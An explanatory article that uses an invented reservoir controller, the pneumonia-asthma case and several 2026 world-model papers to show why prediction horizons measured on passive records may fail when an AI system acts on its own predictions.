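# Prediction horizons measured on passive records and the outcomes of an AI system's own actions

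## What a prediction horizon measures and what changes when the system acts

A prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which a model's error stays within a stated tolerance. Forecasters use it to tell people how many hours or days of a forecast they can rely on for weather, rivers and other systems that are hard to predict far ahead. They usually measure it on past data by comparing what a model predicted with what happened. This works well when the forecaster only observes. But an AI system that acts on the predictions changes the system being predicted, so the horizon measured on past data may no longer hold.

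In an invented example, human operators have run a reservoir's dam for many years and have logged the water level, the rainfall and each day's release of water. Engineers train a model on part of this log, test it on the rest and find that its typical error in predicting the water level stays within 0.30 m up to six days ahead. They then connect the model to a controller, a program that operates the gates by itself. Every morning the controller tries out release plans on the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. The six-day figure comes from years when people operated the gates, and the engineers need to know whether it still holds when the controller operates them.

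### The model and its record

The model in the example is a world model, which predicts how a system will develop, whether or not it is given a sequence of actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, including models that never receive an action as input. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, start from a narrower definition, in which a world model takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state. They also list sensitivity to interventions as a separate capability from predicting over many steps. On their account, a model could predict far ahead and still be wrong about the effect of changing an action.

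The operators' log is a passive record, meaning data from a period when the agent under assessment, here the controller, did not act on the system. The operators acted every day, and such actions affect the data. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) reports that a streamflow model's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.103 higher at a gauge just below a dam when its inputs included the dam's releases. This score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than the average flow. The behaviour policy is the rule by which a person or machine chose the actions in a record. The deployed policy is the rule by which the controller will choose its releases.

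### Measuring the horizon

The engineers split the record by date, train the model on the earlier years and set the later ones aside. The model's accuracy on recorded data not used in training is its held-out skill. Test data can leak into a model even when it is not used in training. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) points out that people who choose an architecture, a threshold or a region after looking at test results also inflate the skill they report. The same paper adds that a new country is not unseen data for a model trained on global weather data, because the model has already learned from every place up to its last training year.

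Next the engineers choose many start dates in the held-out years. For each date, they give the model the history up to that point and run it forward. If the model takes releases as an input, they supply the releases the operators made. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, starts forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC every day of 2020, 732 in total. *WeatherBench 2* considers one year enough for most of its measures, but not for hurricanes or heat waves, which need larger samples. Floods are also rare in a reservoir log, so the average error mostly describes ordinary weeks.

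The engineers then calculate the typical error at each lead time, usually as a root-mean-square error over all start dates, and plot it against lead time. In the invented reservoir the error is 0.05 m at one day and grows by a factor of 1.4 a day, so at n days it is 0.05 × 1.4ⁿ⁻¹ m.

| Lead time (days) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error (m) | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.376 |

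The last step is to read off where the curve crosses the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.30 m, the forecast for day six passes and the forecast for day seven fails, so the horizon is six days.

For errors that grow exponentially, *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) gives a general formula, T ≈ ln(η/ε)/λ, where ε is the initial error, η the tolerance and λ the growth rate. In the reservoir, λ is ln 1.4, or about 0.336 a day, and ln(0.30/0.05) is about 1.79, so the error reaches the tolerance about 5.3 days after day one. Because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error, halving the first day's error adds only about two days. Slowing the growth from a factor of 1.4 a day to 1.2 has a larger effect, extending the horizon from six days to ten.

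The horizon also depends on the tolerance. The same model has a horizon of five days at 0.20 m and seven days at 0.40 m. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, warns that researchers often pick the tolerance arbitrarily and that the horizon depends heavily on this choice. For the reservoir, it is better to set the tolerance at the largest error the release plan can absorb before the water reaches a forbidden level.

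The definition of a prediction horizon can be read in more than one way. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) defines it as the time during which a normalised error stays below a user-set threshold. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) specifies that the error must also have stayed within the threshold at every earlier moment, and it computes a horizon for each starting point before averaging. Reading a single crossing off an averaged curve, as in the reservoir, may give a different number. The condition on earlier moments can also change the result. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026), a neural network's temperature forecasts had larger errors at 6 and 12 hours than at one day. If the tolerance lay between those values, the network would fail by 6 hours under the strict definition, even though its one-day forecast is within the tolerance.

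That paper also scores the high-resolution temperature forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on a coarse global grid. The error is 0.56 K at six hours and 2.42 K at ten days. Climatology, a forecast that gives the usual temperature for the season, has an error of 2.45 K. The Centre's forecast beats climatology up to seven days and roughly equals it at ten, so if the tolerance is "better than climatology", the horizon is between seven and ten days.

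All this requires known outcomes. When the outcome of a forecast isn't known yet, engineers often run several models, or one model several times, and use the disagreement among the runs, called the ensemble spread, to estimate the error. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) states that in a perfect ensemble, the mean spread over many forecasts equals the mean error of the ensemble's average. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) divides spread by error, with a small correction for the number of runs. A ratio near 1 means that the ensemble is well calibrated, and a ratio below 1 means that the runs agree more closely than their accuracy warrants. Engineers who check this ratio on held-out years rely on the same passive record that gave them the horizon.

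### Three questions about what happens next

Someone at the reservoir could put any of these questions to the model:

1. What follows this history? The rain and the water level have been such and such; where will the level be on Friday?
2. What follows this history if these actions are set? Where will the level be on Friday if the gates release a given amount each day until then, whatever anyone would otherwise have chosen?
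3. What follows if this forecast is published? Farmers who read that the level will fall may pump water early, and the level then falls sooner.

An observational prediction estimates what follows a given history, while an interventional prediction estimates what follows that history if someone sets particular actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write the two as P(future | history) and P(future | history, do(actions)). The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the actions from outside while the history stays as it was. Adding the recorded release to the history does not by itself make the prediction interventional, because conditioning on a high release selects the past days on which operators chose one, together with whatever led them to choose it.

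The passive horizon answers only the observational question. Every held-out day carries a release that the behaviour policy chose. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on world models learned from recorded behaviour, writes out what such data contain. The chance of moving from one state to the next is an average over actions:

P(next state | state) = ∫ P(next state | state, action) × π(action | state) d(action)

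Here π is the behaviour policy. If the controller replaces it with its own policy, the left-hand side changes even when the reservoir's physics, the first term under the integral, stays the same. Testing on held-out years cannot reveal this change, because the operators followed π in those years too.

The size of the error can also depend on the action. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Cohn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Lower Columbia River and found that errors in forecasts of reservoir inflow spread wider as the dam upstream released more water. A single error figure for all conditions therefore understates the risk when releases are high. In the paper's case studies, dispatch that let the error estimate vary with the release reduced an index of constraint violations by up to 34.2% compared with dispatch that did not. A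 prediction horizon averaged over moderate releases would be too long for a controller that usually makes large ones.

There are favourable cases. If the log holds everything the operators knew when they chose, and if it contains enough examples of the actions in question, then observational and interventional predictions coincide, and Yu and colleagues mention fully instrumented simulators as a setting where this happens. Elsewhere the horizon can fail to carry over for four reasons:

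- Hidden causes may lie behind the recorded actions, such as a storm warning that reached the operators by telephone and never entered the log; Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that a better fit to the record cannot in general remove the resulting error.
- The controller may bring the reservoir into states that the record does not contain, where the held-out test never scored the model.
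- An optimiser that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to land on plans whose results the model overrates.
- People may react to the forecast and so change the outcome.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of situations. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a world model to predict the text that a simulated household returns after each of an agent's actions. On held-out data, its predictions were exact for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed objects new to it. These figures measure single-step accuracy, not a prediction horizon. Still, average accuracy across both kinds of observations depends on how often the agent looks in new places, and a different policy may lead it to do so more often. Gao and colleagues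 keep updating the world model while the agent trains, because the agent reaches new states and proposes new actions as its policy improves.

### Why this matters for guaranteed-safe AI

The difference between the observational and the interventional question matters most when someone wants to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

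For the reservoir, the specification might require that the chance of overtopping the dam stays below a stated figure, and the verifier would check the controller's release plans against it. That check is made "relative to the world model", so its value depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model that can predict the consequences of any output the AI might produce. The controller's outputs are gate settings, so its world model must predict the effects of interventions. The six-day horizon, measured on records from the operators' years, doesn't measure how far ahead the model can do that.

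"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that tests support a safety claim only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. For example, a million safe miles by self-driving cars may stop being good evidence if human drivers grow used to the cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The paper proposes a world model partly to avoid this dependence. But a world model learned from data and judged by its passive horizon has the same problem, because the horizon is good evidence only if the situations in use resemble the records it was measured on. The paper notes that many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations, and its scale of approaches to world modelling, which runs from 0 to 5, places a trained black-box simulator at level 1, below causal models that human experts have fully audited.

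In response to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for any guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a world model include its own uncertainty, which the verifier can then take into account. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1% a day, a six-day proof about the reservoir would hold with a probability of at least 94%. This works only if ε bounds the model's errors when the controller chooses the releases. If the error rate is then 5% a day, the bound drops to about 74%. A test on records from the operators' years could give a rate of 1% whether the true rate under the controller is 1% or 5%.

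## Deciding whether the record can show the effect of an action

Before the engineers ask how far ahead their model can predict the results of the controller's actions, they need to know whether they can learn those results from the record at all. They should start by finding out which operators chose the recorded actions and what those operators knew. Anything that influenced both the operators' choices and the water level is a confounder. If the log leaves it out, the error it causes is called confounding.

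### A rain warning that never reached the log

To put invented numbers on the unrecorded telephone warnings, suppose that the operators hear of coming rain this way on 30% of days. They release water on 90% of the days with a warning and on 10% of the others. On a day with a warning, a dangerous rise in the water level follows with probability 0.8 if the gates stay shut and 0.5 if the operators release water. On a day without a warning the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.02. Releasing water therefore lowers the risk on both kinds of day. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the counts are:

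| | Days with a release | Rises after a release | Days without a release | Rises without a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2,700 | 1,350 (50%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| No warning | 700 | 14 (2%) | 6,300 | 630 (10%) |
| All days | 3,400 | 1,364 (40.1%) | 6,600 | 870 (13.2%) |

The engineers can see only the bottom row, because the log doesn't separate days with a warning from days without one. In that row a rise follows 40.1% of releases and 13.2% of non-releases, so releasing water seems to triple the risk. The difference comes from the rain. The operators had a warning on 79% of the days when they released water and on less than 5% of the days when they didn't.

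We can calculate the true effects by imagining the same action on all 10,000 days, regardless of the telephone call. If the gates release water every day, there are 3,000 × 0.5 + 7,000 × 0.02 = 1,640 rises, so the risk under do(release) is 16.4%. If the gates stay shut every day, there are 3,000 × 0.8 + 7,000 × 0.1 = 3,100 rises, so the risk under do(no release) is 31.0%.

A model trained on the log will predict a 40.1% risk of a rise after a release and 13.2% otherwise. On held-out years with the same operators, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that rises follow each forecast at the predicted rate. But a controller that uses this model to avoid rises will never release water. Rises will then occur on 31.0% of days, compared with the 13.2% the model predicts and the 22.3% under the operators.

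Relying on held-out scores would even lead the engineers to reject a better model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. On the operators' days, the confounded model scores 0.157, while a model that gives the true effects, 16.4% and 31.0%, scores 0.197. The second model scores worse because the held-out test measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the operators' choices, not how well it predicts the effects of an action.

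### Adjusting for a recorded cause

If the operators had written down the warnings, the engineers could have calculated the true effects from the same 10,000 days. They would use the adjustment formula, in which w is the recorded cause:

P(outcome | do(action)) = Σ P(outcome | action, w) × P(w), summed over all values of w

For a release, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.164. The ordinary conditional probability gives the wrong answer only because it weights the same risks by P(w | action) instead of P(w). Its weights for a release are 0.794 and 0.206, the shares of release days with and without a warning, and the result is 0.401.

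*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) lists three conditions under which the conditional probability given a recorded history and an action equals the interventional probability. Averaging this probability over the histories gives the adjustment formula.

- Consistency means that the outcome after a recorded action is the outcome that would follow if someone set that action. This could fail at the reservoir if the operators opened the gates slowly over a morning and the controller opens them at once, although the log calls both a release.
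- Exchangeability means that, among days with the same recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to what would have happened under either action. The unrecorded telephone call violates this condition.
- Positivity means that each action had some chance of occurring after each history in question, so that the record isn't missing state and action combinations.

The cause also has to come before the action. If the engineers adjusted for that evening's water level, they would remove part of the effect they want to measure, because the release itself lowers that level.

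The log alone can't confirm exchangeability, because it doesn't show which inputs to the operators' decisions are missing from it. The engineers have to ask the operators how they decided, then look for each input in the log. They may be able to recover some of the missing ones elsewhere, for example from the weather service's archive of warnings.

If the warnings are lost, the log still limits how large or small the effects can be. The operators released water on 3,400 days, and 1,364 rises followed. Nobody knows what a release would have done on the other 6,600 days. Rises might have followed on none of them or all of them, so the risk under do(release) is between 13.6% and 79.6%. By the same reasoning, the risk under do(no release) is between 8.7% and 42.7%. These ranges overlap, so the log can't show which action is safer. More years of the same log wouldn't narrow them, because they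 are this wide even when the engineers know every percentage exactly.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) But a rule-learning program in the project learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

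The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of intensive care.

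The reservoir log contains the action but not its cause. The pneumonia data had the opposite gap, because they included asthma, the cause of the treatment, but not the treatment itself. The model's 46 inputs covered the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. It therefore predicted the risk of death under the care doctors were giving at the time, and a new admission rule would have changed that care.

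Held-out patients had received the same kind of care, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up separate, readable curves for the inputs and for some pairs of inputs. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, but it too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. They could correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but present this as something to investigate.

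The original team found the asthma problem because the rule was easy to read. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor and thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. The team knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but decided not to use the networks because they might contain similar errors that nobody could see.

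Caruana (2022) says in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, which is an observational question. The same test score can therefore be good evidence for an insurer but poor evidence for a hospital deciding whom to admit.

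### Formal results on world models

Several papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to world models. In a study of robots that handle objects, *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that the recorded transition from one state to the next equals the one that would follow if the action were set by intervention, given consistency, positivity, no hidden confounding of the action, and modularity. Modularity means that setting the action replaces the rule that chose it and changes nothing else in the system.

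The proof writes the recorded and interventional transitions as averages over hidden physical properties, such as an object's mass or friction. As in the reservoir example, the averages differ only in their weights. The recorded transition weights the properties by their probability given the history and the action, while the interventional transition uses their probability given the history alone. If whoever chose the action knew only the history, the action adds no information about the properties, so the weights are the same.

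A hidden variable causes confounding only when the decision-maker acted on information about it that the log lacks. Suppose that soil wetness above the reservoir affects how much rain runs into it, and the log has no soil measurements. The missing measurements make the forecasts less certain, but they don't bias the estimated effect of a release if the operators knew only what was in the log about the soil. The estimate is biased if the operators opened the gates because they had driven past waterlogged fields on their way to work. Yang and colleagues list four remedies: randomised exploration, logging the inputs that only the original decision-maker saw, assumptions about stand-in variables, and an explicit model of the confounding.

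Yu uses a small example to show why more data of the same kind cannot help. A hidden coin lands on 0 or 1, and a demonstrator who sees the coin always chooses the matching action. In one environment the outcome equals the action, and in the other it equals the coin. Both environments produce the same record, in which action 0 precedes outcome 0 half the time and action 1 precedes outcome 1 the other half. If someone sets the action to 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment but only half the time in the second. Any method that uses only the record gives the same answer for both environments, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

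Song and Cai calculate a minimum size for the error. Their interventional risk gap theorem concerns the best possible predictor under the recorded distribution, the one that an unlimited amount of passive data would give. When an agent sets the action, this predictor's mean squared error is at least

E ‖ E[next state | state, do(action)] − prediction(state, action) ‖²

This error is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true interventional mean, and it adds to the error from unavoidable randomness in the outcome. For the reservoir, with a rise counted as 1 and no rise as 0, it is (0.401 − 0.164)² ≈ 0.056 for a release and (0.132 − 0.310)² ≈ 0.032 for no release.

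The bound is above zero only if the prediction differs from the interventional mean. Song and Cai calculate the bound for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a hidden variable that affects both the action and the next state. It equals γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden variable's influence on the next state, V describes how that influence enters, and μ is the change in the hidden variable's average when someone sets the action instead of observing it. The bound is zero if the hidden variable has no influence on the next state (γ = 0).

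A second theorem, also for the linear case, shows that the error spreads to later parts of the system along every causal path, and that the paths can enlarge it, shrink it or cancel it out. A confounded estimate for one gate might therefore cause little error at one downstream gauge and a lot at another.

Song and Cai tested these results on artificial systems in which they could set the confounding. As they raised the confounding parameter γ from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of a model that learned from passive sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. In a separate test, the gap between the two models' errors grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as the models predicted further ahead. In another, the gap shrank from 0.254 to 0.132 as the observed variables carried more information about the hidden one, but it didn't close. These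 results confirm that the theorems describe such systems, but engineers can't use them to estimate how much confounding to expect in a real log.

The way developers collect data for world models can also introduce confounding. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learning world models through interventions, describes a hidden cause that affects both the behaviour policy and the scene in the images. A model can then fit the logs by attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and the mistake doesn't show up in its prediction error. Yu and colleagues point to the growing practice of training world models on videos of people. Nobody recorded the actions in these videos, so another model has to infer them, and the videos don't contain everything the person knew when choosing what to do. Both gaps undermine the argument that observational and interventional predictions are the same.

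Even without confounding, a record can't answer some questions about actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes three levels of causal question, called seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining covers questions such as whether yesterday's rise would have happened if the gates had stayed shut. Yang and colleagues prove that factual data can determine the average effect of switching actions but not how often the switch would do harm in the same situation. Suppose that on reservoir days with a warning, a release lowers the risk of a rise from 80% to 50%. Releases might never cause a rise, or they might cause one on as many as 20% of those days and prevent one on as many as 50%. This uncertainty matters to an investigator who wants to know whether a particular release caused a flood, but not to engineers who need only the total risk under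 each action.

### When a passive record is enough

Passive data can show the effect of an action when engineers know how the recorded actions were chosen. The simplest case is when the behaviour policy was a computer program. If a program operated the gates for ten years using only the logged water level and rainfall, the engineers need to adjust only for those two readings, because the program based its actions on nothing else. Any other influence on the water level adds uncertainty but doesn't bias the result. The engineers still need days on which the program acted differently after similar readings, and a program that follows a fixed rule may never have done so.

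Choosing actions at random can also reveal their effect. Suppose that, on some mornings in the invented log, the operators drew lots to decide whether to test the gates by releasing water. Warnings would then be equally common on release and non-release days, apart from chance variation. The plain averages for those mornings would approach 16.4% and 31.0%, even if nobody knew that the warnings existed. With 100 mornings of each kind, the expected difference of 14.6 percentage points would be about two and a half times its standard error. The engineers would therefore learn more about the effect of a release from these 200 mornings than from 10,000 ordinary days. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get better data, so this option is often unavailable in medicine.

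### The fluctuation-response theorem

Under certain conditions, physicists can use the fluctuation-response theorem and a record of a system's natural movements to calculate how it would respond to a push, without anyone having pushed it. *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory* (Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani, 2020) uses the theorem to find causes in time series.

For a system with one variable x, the theorem gives the average change at time t, per unit of push at time 0, as

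R(t) = −⟨ x(t) × ∂ ln p(x)/∂x, evaluated at x(0) ⟩

Here p is the system's stationary distribution, which describes how often the undisturbed system takes each value in the long run. The angle brackets stand for an average over the undisturbed record. With several variables, the same formula gives the response of each variable to a push on any other.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The record covers the full state, meaning every variable that matters for what happens next. The system is then a Markov process, whose future depends only on its present state.
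- The stationary distribution exists, is smooth and is nowhere zero.
- The push is small.

The proof uses the fact that a system pushed from x to x + δ behaves afterwards like one that reached x + δ by itself. The record contains many moments when the system reached x + δ by itself, so it also contains what happened next. Baldovin and colleagues derive the formula from this by shifting the distribution of starting points by δ and keeping only the terms proportional to δ. The record must include the full state, because otherwise two moments that look the same in it could have different futures.

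The formula becomes simple for a linear system. Take an invented system that keeps 80% of its value at each step and receives some random Gaussian noise:

x(t+1) = 0.8 × x(t) + noise

The stationary distribution is normal with mean zero and variance σ², so ∂ ln p/∂x is −x/σ². The formula then reduces to R(t) = ⟨x(t) x(0)⟩/σ², the correlation between the variable's values t steps apart. In a long record of this system, the correlation is 0.8 at one step, 0.64 at two and 0.512 at three. A push of 0.5 therefore shifts the variable by an average of 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256 after three steps. An observer can calculate this number from the record alone, and it matches the average result of many actual pushes. In a linear system the result is exact for pushes of any size.

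Baldovin and colleagues also show that the formula can fail when part of the state is missing from the record. They built a linear system in which one variable drives two others, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. The formula correctly gave the response of one driven variable to a push on the other when the record included all three variables, but it gave a completely different answer when they hid the common driver. If every coefficient is 0.5 and the driven variables have no effect on each other, the two-variable calculation gives a response of about 0.08 after one step, when the true response is zero. Adding past values of the visible variables didn't solve the problem and could make the estimate worse. At the reservoir, the telephone warning is this kind of hidden driver.

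Nonlinear systems are harder because the engineers need to know the shape of the stationary distribution, which is difficult to estimate with many variables. Baldovin and colleagues found that the linear formula is still a useful approximation if the nonlinearity is weak. Di Antonio and Vinci (2025), in *Non-linear correlations underlie linear response and causality*, avoid needing the distribution's formula by including functions of the variables, such as squares and cubes, in the correlations. In three test systems with two variables each, adding squares barely improved on the linear formula, while adding cubes reproduced the response fully. They say that a good set of functions is generally not trivial to find.

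*Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to estimate responses from time series. The researchers report at least qualitative estimates of the causal links in fully nonlinear systems. They consider the approach especially useful where laboratory experiments are impossible, as in geophysics, although researchers with a weather or climate model can still perturb the model.

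### How an optimising agent breaks the conditions

Even if the reservoir log contained the full state, the controller would probably break the condition that the push is small. A linear response model predicts that doubling the push doubles its effect. If the benefit grows in proportion to the effect, the optimiser will always choose the largest push the gates allow, even when that push is too large for the prediction to be reliable.

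The controller also acts every day, so its pushes add up. In the linear system above, a push of 0.5 at every step eventually moves the average by 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 2.5. If the noise has a variance of 1, the undisturbed system has a standard deviation of about 1.67, so a single push is 0.3 standard deviations and the accumulated shift is 1.5 standard deviations. This sum is correct for a linear system, but in a reservoir, water also flows out over the spillway once the level passes its top, and correlations from years when the level stayed below it contain no information about that outflow.

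Predictions from the record can also be wrong for small pushes if the controller replaces the people whose decisions shaped the record. Suppose the system's physics would keep 95% of a deviation at each step and the operators always removed another 15 percentage points, giving the 80% in the record. The theorem correctly predicts that a push of 0.5 shrinks to 0.256 after three steps if the operators carry on as before. If the controller takes over and stops making the operators' correction, the coefficient rises to 0.95 and about 0.43 remains. The prediction then fails because the controller has changed the stationary process on which the theorem relies.

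## Measuring how far the agent's actions leave the record

Suppose the engineers have found every input to the operators' decisions in the log, so that no hidden cause remains. The six-day horizon can still fail, because the controller may choose releases in situations where the operators never chose them. The log then has no examples of what happens next. Coverage is the extent to which a record contains the state and action combinations that the deployed policy will produce. The controller can leave the record in three ways:

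- It reaches new states. The operators never let the reservoir fall below 40 m, and the controller lets it fall to 38 m.
- It takes new actions, such as opening the gates wider than the operators ever did.
- It combines familiar states and actions in new ways. The operators made small releases at low levels and large ones at high levels. The controller makes a large release at a low level to make room for a coming storm. The log has many low levels and many large releases, but no day with both.

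Comparing each variable's range in the record with its range when the agent acts will reveal new states and new actions, but not new combinations, because each value in them already appears in the record.

### How a model can learn to ignore the action

In many records, the action is largely predictable from the state. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) reports that history alone accounts for most of the variance in actions in three of its five test environments. In such records, a model can predict the next state well without using the action.

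To see this at the reservoir, leave out the rain, let x be the level in metres above its target, and measure a release a by how far it lowers the level. Tomorrow's level is then x − a. If the operators always release a fifth of the excess, a = 0.2x, then tomorrow's level is 0.8x on every day in the log. Two models fit this log perfectly:

- Model A predicts x − a.
- Model B predicts 0.8x, whatever the release.

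When the level is 1.0 m above target, the operators release 0.2 m and both models correctly predict 0.8 m. If the controller evaluates a release of 0.6 m, model A correctly predicts 0.4 m, but model B still predicts 0.8 m. Model B's error of 0.40 m exceeds the tolerance of 0.30 m on the first day, although neither model makes any error at any lead time on held-out days with the same operators.

*AnyGoal* describes this failure in general terms. A model trained on recorded behaviour may approximate the average transition under the behaviour policy, even when it receives a particular action as input:

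prediction(next state | state, action) ≈ P(next state | state)

The right-hand side already averages over the behaviour policy's actions, so the supplied action doesn't affect it. If the behaviour policy takes exactly one action in each state, a model of this kind has zero training error. Yu proves that any predictor that doesn't use the proposed action has an error on "what if" questions that more data cannot remove. This error is at least the average divergence between the future each proposed action produces and the mix of all those futures.

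To detect the problem, *AnyGoal* holds a recorded state fixed, replaces the recorded action a with n alternatives a′, and measures how much the model's output f changes:

S(state) = (1/n) Σ ‖ f(state, a) − f(state, a′) ‖, summed over the alternatives

At 1.0 m above target, with alternative releases of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 m, model A's predictions change by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 m, so its score is about 0.27 m. Model B scores zero. A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because some actions have no effect, such as driving a robot into a wall it already touches. In all four of its environments, *AnyGoal* found lower scores in states where the recorded expert had little choice of action given the goal.

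The same problem appears in robot models that developers have already released. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful action sequences, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and then had the models predict the outcomes. On one set of simulated tasks, a model trained further on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 sequences that had failed. Its AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.495, no better than chance. After training on other altered sequences and their true outcomes, the model predicted success for 30% of the failed sequences, and its AUC was 0.743. However, the share of successful sequences for which it wrongly predicted failure rose from 31% to 38%.

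Adding failures to the data isn't enough to repair a model. Xu and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from altered sequences and from a robot policy's ordinary attempts. The average gap between the values the model gave to successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered sequences and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. An altered sequence starts from the same situation as a successful one, so it shows what a different action would have done there.

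Engineers can look for this weakness before they train a model. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, score a model by how much its predictions improve when it receives the action. They prove that this score cannot exceed I(action; next state | state), the information the action adds about the next state once the current state is known. This quantity is zero in the reservoir log because the level already determines the release.

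The theorem's score and information cover the same states and actions, so the theorem doesn't rule out correct predictions elsewhere. Model A predicts correctly there because it has the subtraction built in. A model without such built-in knowledge needs a record with more varied actions. In a simulated manipulation task, Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes they had collected for this purpose to 3,000 expert demonstrations. A model trained on the combined data predicted the robot gripper's movements as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

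### AnyGoal's test of new combinations

*AnyGoal* is a benchmark for new combinations of familiar states and actions. It has four simulated base tasks:

- In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a narrow opening.
- In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.
- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot.
- In Cube, a robot picks up a cube and places it elsewhere.

Eight variants keep the physics of these tasks but change the goal. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent must go around the block it learned to push. The benchmark provides 400 episodes of each variant.

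The researchers used three checks to confirm that each variable, or small group of variables such as a position, stays within the training data:

- Range: at least 99% of the variant's values lie between the smallest and largest training values. This check doesn't apply to angles.
- Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for spread and correlation: at least 95% of the values lie within the distance that contains 99% of the training data.
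- Density: at least 95% of the values lie where the training data are at least as dense as at the edge of their sparsest 1%.

Every variant passed. A fourth test checks for new combinations of action and state. It applies a density threshold to the whole combination, which has up to 33 dimensions, and gives the share of the variant's combinations that the training data cover.

The researchers trained eight models on the base tasks alone. Five learned from images. The other three received the true positions and angles, so they couldn't fail by misreading an image. The researchers measured the mean squared error of each model's predictions 5 and 25 steps ahead, then used the model to plan actions towards a goal. The table gives the results for a transformer, one of the three models that received the true positions and angles. Its error columns give the error as a multiple of the error on the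 base task.

| Variant | Error at 5 steps | Error at 25 steps | Planning success, base task → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free movement** | | | |
| TR-Route (TwoRoom) | 0.05× | 0.06× | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid-T (Push-T) | 1.2× | not measured | 93% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg (Insert-Peg) | 1.5× | 3.0× | 74% → 92% |
| Cube-Hop (Cube) | 14× | 32× | 30% → 95% |
| **Contact with an object** | | | |
| Stack-T (Push-T) | 476× | 159× | 93% → 71% |
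| Push-T Antigoal (Push-T) | 52× | 30× | 93% → 81% |
| Extract-Peg (Insert-Peg) | 54× | 34× | 74% → 17% |
| Cube-Diagonal (Cube) | 940× | 842× | 30% → 19% |

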